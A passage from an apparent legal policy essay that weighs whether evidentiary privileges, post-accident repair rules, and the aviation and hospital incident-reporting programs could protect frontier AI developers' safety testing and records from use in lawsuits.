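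Most courts have been reluctant to extend the self-critical analysis privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ordered a cruise company to hand over records of routine safety reviews from before an accident. It reasoned that companies already have good reasons to conduct such reviews, including the wish to avoid lawsuits. A frontier developer therefore cannot count on this privilege for a safety case.

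Companies often try to use attorney-client privilege instead by having lawyers direct the investigation. The privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. This arrangement can also make the investigation worse, because lawyers who doubt that the privilege will hold may discourage the candor it is meant to encourage. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to data breaches and found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a final report or recommend improvements, in case a court later rejected the claim of privilege.

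Viscusi proposes a one-sided rule. If a company followed the government's methods and its analysis showed that a safety feature cost more than it was worth, the company could show the analysis to a jury, but the plaintiff could not introduce it separately. The company would get no protection if the analysis showed the feature was worth its cost and the company left it out. This rule would reward careful analysis of common accidents, for which companies have good data. It would work badly for frontier AI, because no accepted method can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and a developer could get the protection by choosing a low estimate.

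### Repairs made after an accident

American law already protects one kind of safety work, the precautions a defendant takes after an injury. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use such a precaution to prove negligence or a defect if it would have made the injury less likely. If Larkfield added a filter after the blackout, the hospitals could not use it as evidence that the model had been unsafe. They could mention it for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim by Larkfield that such a filter was impossible.

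The rule does fairly little harm to plaintiffs' cases, because they can still prove by other means that the precaution was available. But it would not have protected the engineer's memo, because the memo came before the accident. Many courts also hold that the rule covers only the repair, not the investigation that led to it. If criminals used the model again after Larkfield added the filter, the new victims could use the filter as evidence, because Larkfield had added it before they were hurt.

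The rule may do little to encourage repairs. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's highest court refused to apply the state's version to strict product liability. The court thought a mass manufacturer would improve a dangerous product anyway, because leaving it unchanged would invite more lawsuits. An AI developer that serves millions of people from its own computers has the same incentive.

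### Incident reports in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975 and transferred it to NASA the next year, because pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes identifying details and shares the lessons. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except for accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days and meets certain other conditions. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

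People clearly will report mistakes when the protection is simple and whoever receives the report cannot punish them. It is harder to tell how many accidents the program has prevented, since flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period. The program also protects individuals facing a regulator, whereas an AI developer mainly fears lawsuits from injured people.

Courts have disagreed about whether crash victims can obtain reports that airline employees make under a separate program run by airlines and the FAA. In 1997, a federal court recognized a limited privilege for these reports in a case over an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, but another refused to do so in 2008 in a case over a Comair crash in Lexington, Kentucky. Airlines kept running the program after the 2008 ruling, which suggests that reporting can survive without a firm guarantee that the reports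 won't be used in lawsuits.

Plaintiffs suing for damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash, but they can generally use its investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI would let an agency investigate candidly while leaving the facts available to the people who were hurt.

### Protected safety work in hospitals

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives American hospitals much broader protection. A hospital can send reports and analyses of medical errors to a patient safety organization, and plaintiffs generally cannot obtain them. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record or other original records.

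Hospitals and patients have repeatedly disputed what the federal privilege covers. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to records of medical errors, and in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017) the state's highest court held that the federal law did not protect reports that Florida required hospitals to keep. A legislature that created a similar privilege for AI would have to decide whether to include records that statutes such as SB 53 require.

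A 2019 survey by the health department's inspector general found that 59 percent of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Of those, 80 percent said the organization's feedback had helped prevent later harm. The second figure is encouraging, but it is based on the hospitals' own opinion.

Legal protection also cannot make people report a problem they have not recognized. The inspector general estimated in 2012 that hospitals' internal reporting systems captured only 14 percent of events that harmed patients. Staff often did not report an event because they did not think it counted as reportable harm. The data came from 2008, before the new organizations were well established, but most states already had some privilege for reviews by fellow doctors.

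### Whether openness lowers a careful developer's exposure

Some companies may overestimate the danger of being open. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a developer that takes substantial precautions is less likely to hurt anyone, and less likely to lose in court if it does. Testing and good records help it choose those precautions and prove that it took them.

The best evidence that openness can reduce lawsuits comes from hospitals that admit their mistakes. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters and that claims took less time to resolve. The study had no comparison group, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. A later study of Massachusetts hospitals, which included a comparison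 group, found that liability outcomes improved at some hospitals and did not worsen at any.

These hospitals disclosed errors to one patient at a time and could afford to compensate those they had harmed. A developer whose model caused a blackout would face thousands of claimants and might not have enough money to pay them. The nuclear industry is a closer comparison, but the finding that thorough records can reduce liability there is based on professional opinion rather than a comparison of companies with and without good records.

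In their lawsuit against OpenAI, Adam Raine's parents are already using test results that the company chose to publish to argue that its earlier testing was inadequate. Had OpenAI published nothing, they would have had to find that evidence in discovery, if it existed at all. A duty to publish that applied to every large developer would reduce the disadvantage of publishing, because no company could gain an advantage by withholding its results. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but it lets them decide how thoroughly to investigate.
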